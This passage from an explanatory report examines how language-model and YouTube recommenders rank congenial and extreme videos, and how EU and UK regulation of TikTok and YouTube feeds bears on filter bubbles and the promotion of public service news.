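| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Told only to personalise | Also told to broaden and demote |
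|---|---|---|---|
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Most like what the viewer watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Congenial | 0.50 | 0.59–0.71 | Lower by 0.13–0.24 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

When the models' only task was to personalise, they matched people's topics better than YouTube did, but they also favoured videos that fit the viewer's politics. Two of them moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, with scores of 0.61 and 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.50, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from YouTube's score. They don't know why it behaved differently.

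The problem also occurs without language models. A simpler method, which ranked videos by how similar their embeddings were to those of videos the person had watched, scored 0.69 for congenial videos and 0.68 for conspiratorial or extreme ones. If a person's history contains conspiracy videos, a system that selects similar videos will tend to recommend more of them.

The extra instructions more than reversed this effect, so all three models ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube had. The models lost much of the relevance they had gained by personalising, but still did at least as well as YouTube on both relevance measures. The range of political views in the top ten was wider than without the instructions, though not detectably wider than in YouTube's original order.

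"Relevance" here means resemblance to certain videos, not how likely people are to choose a video. In the 1.1% of sessions where the person next watched a video from the list, YouTube had ranked that video well above chance. So YouTube may be better at predicting people's choices than its scores of about 0.5 suggest. Nobody watched anything from the reordered lists, so the experiment can't show whether viewers would like them.

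Unreliable labels are another weakness. Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify conspiratorial and extreme videos, but only 62% of the videos it flagged belonged in that category according to people's final decisions. Two people labelling the same videos also often disagreed. A platform that demoted videos using these labels would wrongly demote many of them.

The researchers also tested whether the models were matching people's politics or only their topics. They created artificial histories about one subject from one side, then had the models choose between videos on the same subject from the opposite side and videos on other subjects from the same side. For abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos on the same subject higher, even though this promoted the opposing view. For elections, they tended to rank videos from the viewer's side higher.

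When every video was about the same subject, the models ranked videos from the viewer's side higher. For viewers of ordinary right-leaning videos about immigration or elections, they ranked strongly right-leaning videos above ordinary ones, but on abortion they ranked the ordinary ones higher. The immigration and election results suggest one way a rabbit hole could form, although the test covered only a single step. YouTube's newer recommender also starts from a language model, but it may behave differently because engineers train it on watch histories instead of giving it written instructions like those in the test.

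### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly leaves ranking decisions to platforms but requires them to explain those decisions. Under Article 27, platforms must describe in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and explain why some factors count more than others. They must also tell users about any options for changing those factors.

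They don't have to publish exact weights, so the law doesn't reveal how much a past search counts.

Article 38 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok. They must offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that doesn't involve profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. A homepage based on interests inferred from your past searches wouldn't qualify, but a list of the most popular videos in your country would.

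A feed that doesn't profile users can't narrow in response to one person's behaviour, but it can still be lopsided. The French audit by Figeac and colleagues found lopsided recommendations of politicians' channels.

The DSA's broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create and take effective steps to reduce them. On 6 November 2026, EU regulators accused TikTok of failing to do this. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

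This accusation is about mental health, while most research on filter bubbles is about politics. A feed could do this kind of harm without showing any extreme videos or changing anyone's opinions. A TikTok feed that is 44.5% cooking, like those in Kaplan and colleagues' audit, is harmless, but the same share of videos about extreme dieting could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok recognises the problem in its own risk report. TikTok says it avoids recommending series of similar videos on subjects that could become harmful through repetition, but it doesn't specify in the report how much repetition it allows. To support its claim that the remaining risk is only "medium", TikTok cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

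Isola objects that the number of removals can't show whether people still get long runs of permitted videos on the same theme. That seems right. A better test would be to give new accounts a history of watching sad videos, then count the sad videos among the next 200 they are shown, with and without TikTok's safeguards. Outside researchers could run the test with the safeguards on, but only TikTok can switch them off.

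Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European officials described the case against TikTok as their first direct challenge to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can contest the findings, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue if the European Commission confirms them. In February, the Commission had already called for changes to the recommender and effective screen-time breaks (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*).

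So far, the proceedings have had little effect on the feed. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts the November announcement as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that none has had far-reaching consequences. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, but those don't affect which videos it recommends. The Commission asked YouTube for information about its recommender in October 2024, though such a request isn't an accusation.

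### The UK's plan to promote public service news

The UK government's *Watch this space*, a consultation paper published in June 2026, proposes exploring a law to make trustworthy news prominent on social media and possibly on video platforms such as YouTube. The law would cover news from public service broadcasters such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, and might also cover national and local newspapers.

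For these broadcasters' other programmes, the government would prefer voluntary agreements, such as the one the BBC and YouTube announced in January 2026. It would consider legislation if those didn't go far enough. Ofcom, the media regulator, had already recommended action on this in *Public service content should be findable on YouTube*.

The government argues that algorithms favour engagement over value and risk creating filter bubbles. It also points to the riots after the 2024 Southport stabbings, when Ofcom noted that recommendations had helped spread misleading and divisive claims. It cites research showing that people who get news from public service broadcasters are less polarised and better at identifying important facts. But this may be because less polarised people are more likely to watch the BBC.

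The experiment by Yu and colleagues supports part of the government's case. When YouTube mixed more news into people's recommendations, they watched more of it, although their attitudes didn't measurably change. A banner linking to the news section had no detectable effect, which suggests that the form of the rule matters. A separate row of BBC videos at the top of the homepage might work more like the banner, so the UK government's plan to test different methods is sensible.

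YouTube objected to such rules before the government published its plan. In *The future of discovery*, Wheeldon (2026) argues on the company's behalf that viewers should decide what they watch, and that promoting channels chosen by a government would push independent creators down the list. Sood (2026) reports in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* that YouTube emailed creators in July to warn them about the proposal.

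YouTube is right that promoting one video displaces another. Its claim that viewers decide which videos are recommended is less convincing, because it already promotes sources it considers high-quality on news and medicine. Viewers therefore don't make that decision alone now, and the government's plan would take part of it away from YouTube.

The trade group CCIA (2026), whose members include Google, objects instead that public service broadcasters have lost their share of people's attention because they have far more competitors, which doesn't mean that people can't find their programmes. The distinction is fair, but the two problems are connected. Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment could always have searched for news, yet they watched much more of it when it appeared in their recommendations.

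The consultation closed on 31 August 2026. On 25 September, *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) examined whether forcing platforms to promote this news was workable. The government still hadn't decided by then whether to do so.

### Who should decide what a balanced feed is

Balancing a feed requires a definition of balance. Yu and colleagues chose one left-leaning and one right-leaning video for every two centrist ones, and relied on a private company to rate the outlets. Another team could reasonably have matched the mix to how people voted, or to the videos available.

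An even split can also be a bad idea. In the experiment by Ng and colleagues, anti-vaccine videos made up less than 6% of recommendations even for people who were looking for them. A feed that gave equal space to both sides would raise their share to 50%. On a question of fact, most people would probably want the evidence to influence the mix, which would require somebody to judge it.

Platforms have the data and can test a change on millions of people within days. But they earn money from viewing time, and outsiders can't check most of what they do, as YouTube's 70% figure shows. The Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), from a branch of the UK's National Union of Journalists, argues for guaranteed prominence. It says that YouTube's algorithm would otherwise determine what news people see, and that this isn't the same as viewer choice.

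Governments answer to voters, but they also have an interest in how the news covers them. Tax Research's *Is politics on YouTube to be censored?* (2026) asks who would decide which providers count as "trusted", and what would happen to independent commentators who challenge mainstream opinion. The worry is reasonable, especially since the UK government is reviewing the BBC's Royal Charter while considering promoting the BBC's news. An independent regulator could choose the providers using published criteria, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

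The case for regulation seems strongest where a rule can target a harm without favouring particular sources. For example, a regulator could require TikTok to limit long runs of videos about self-harm, and check whether it complied. Promoting particular news providers is easier to justify during a riot or a flood, when people urgently need accurate information, than at other times.

For everyday political viewing, there is a good case for letting people choose how their videos are ranked. Ghasemian and colleagues gave their models short instructions in ordinary text, and viewers could write their own, as they can with CTRL-Rec. But somebody still has to choose the default for viewers who don't, and at the moment that is mostly the platform.
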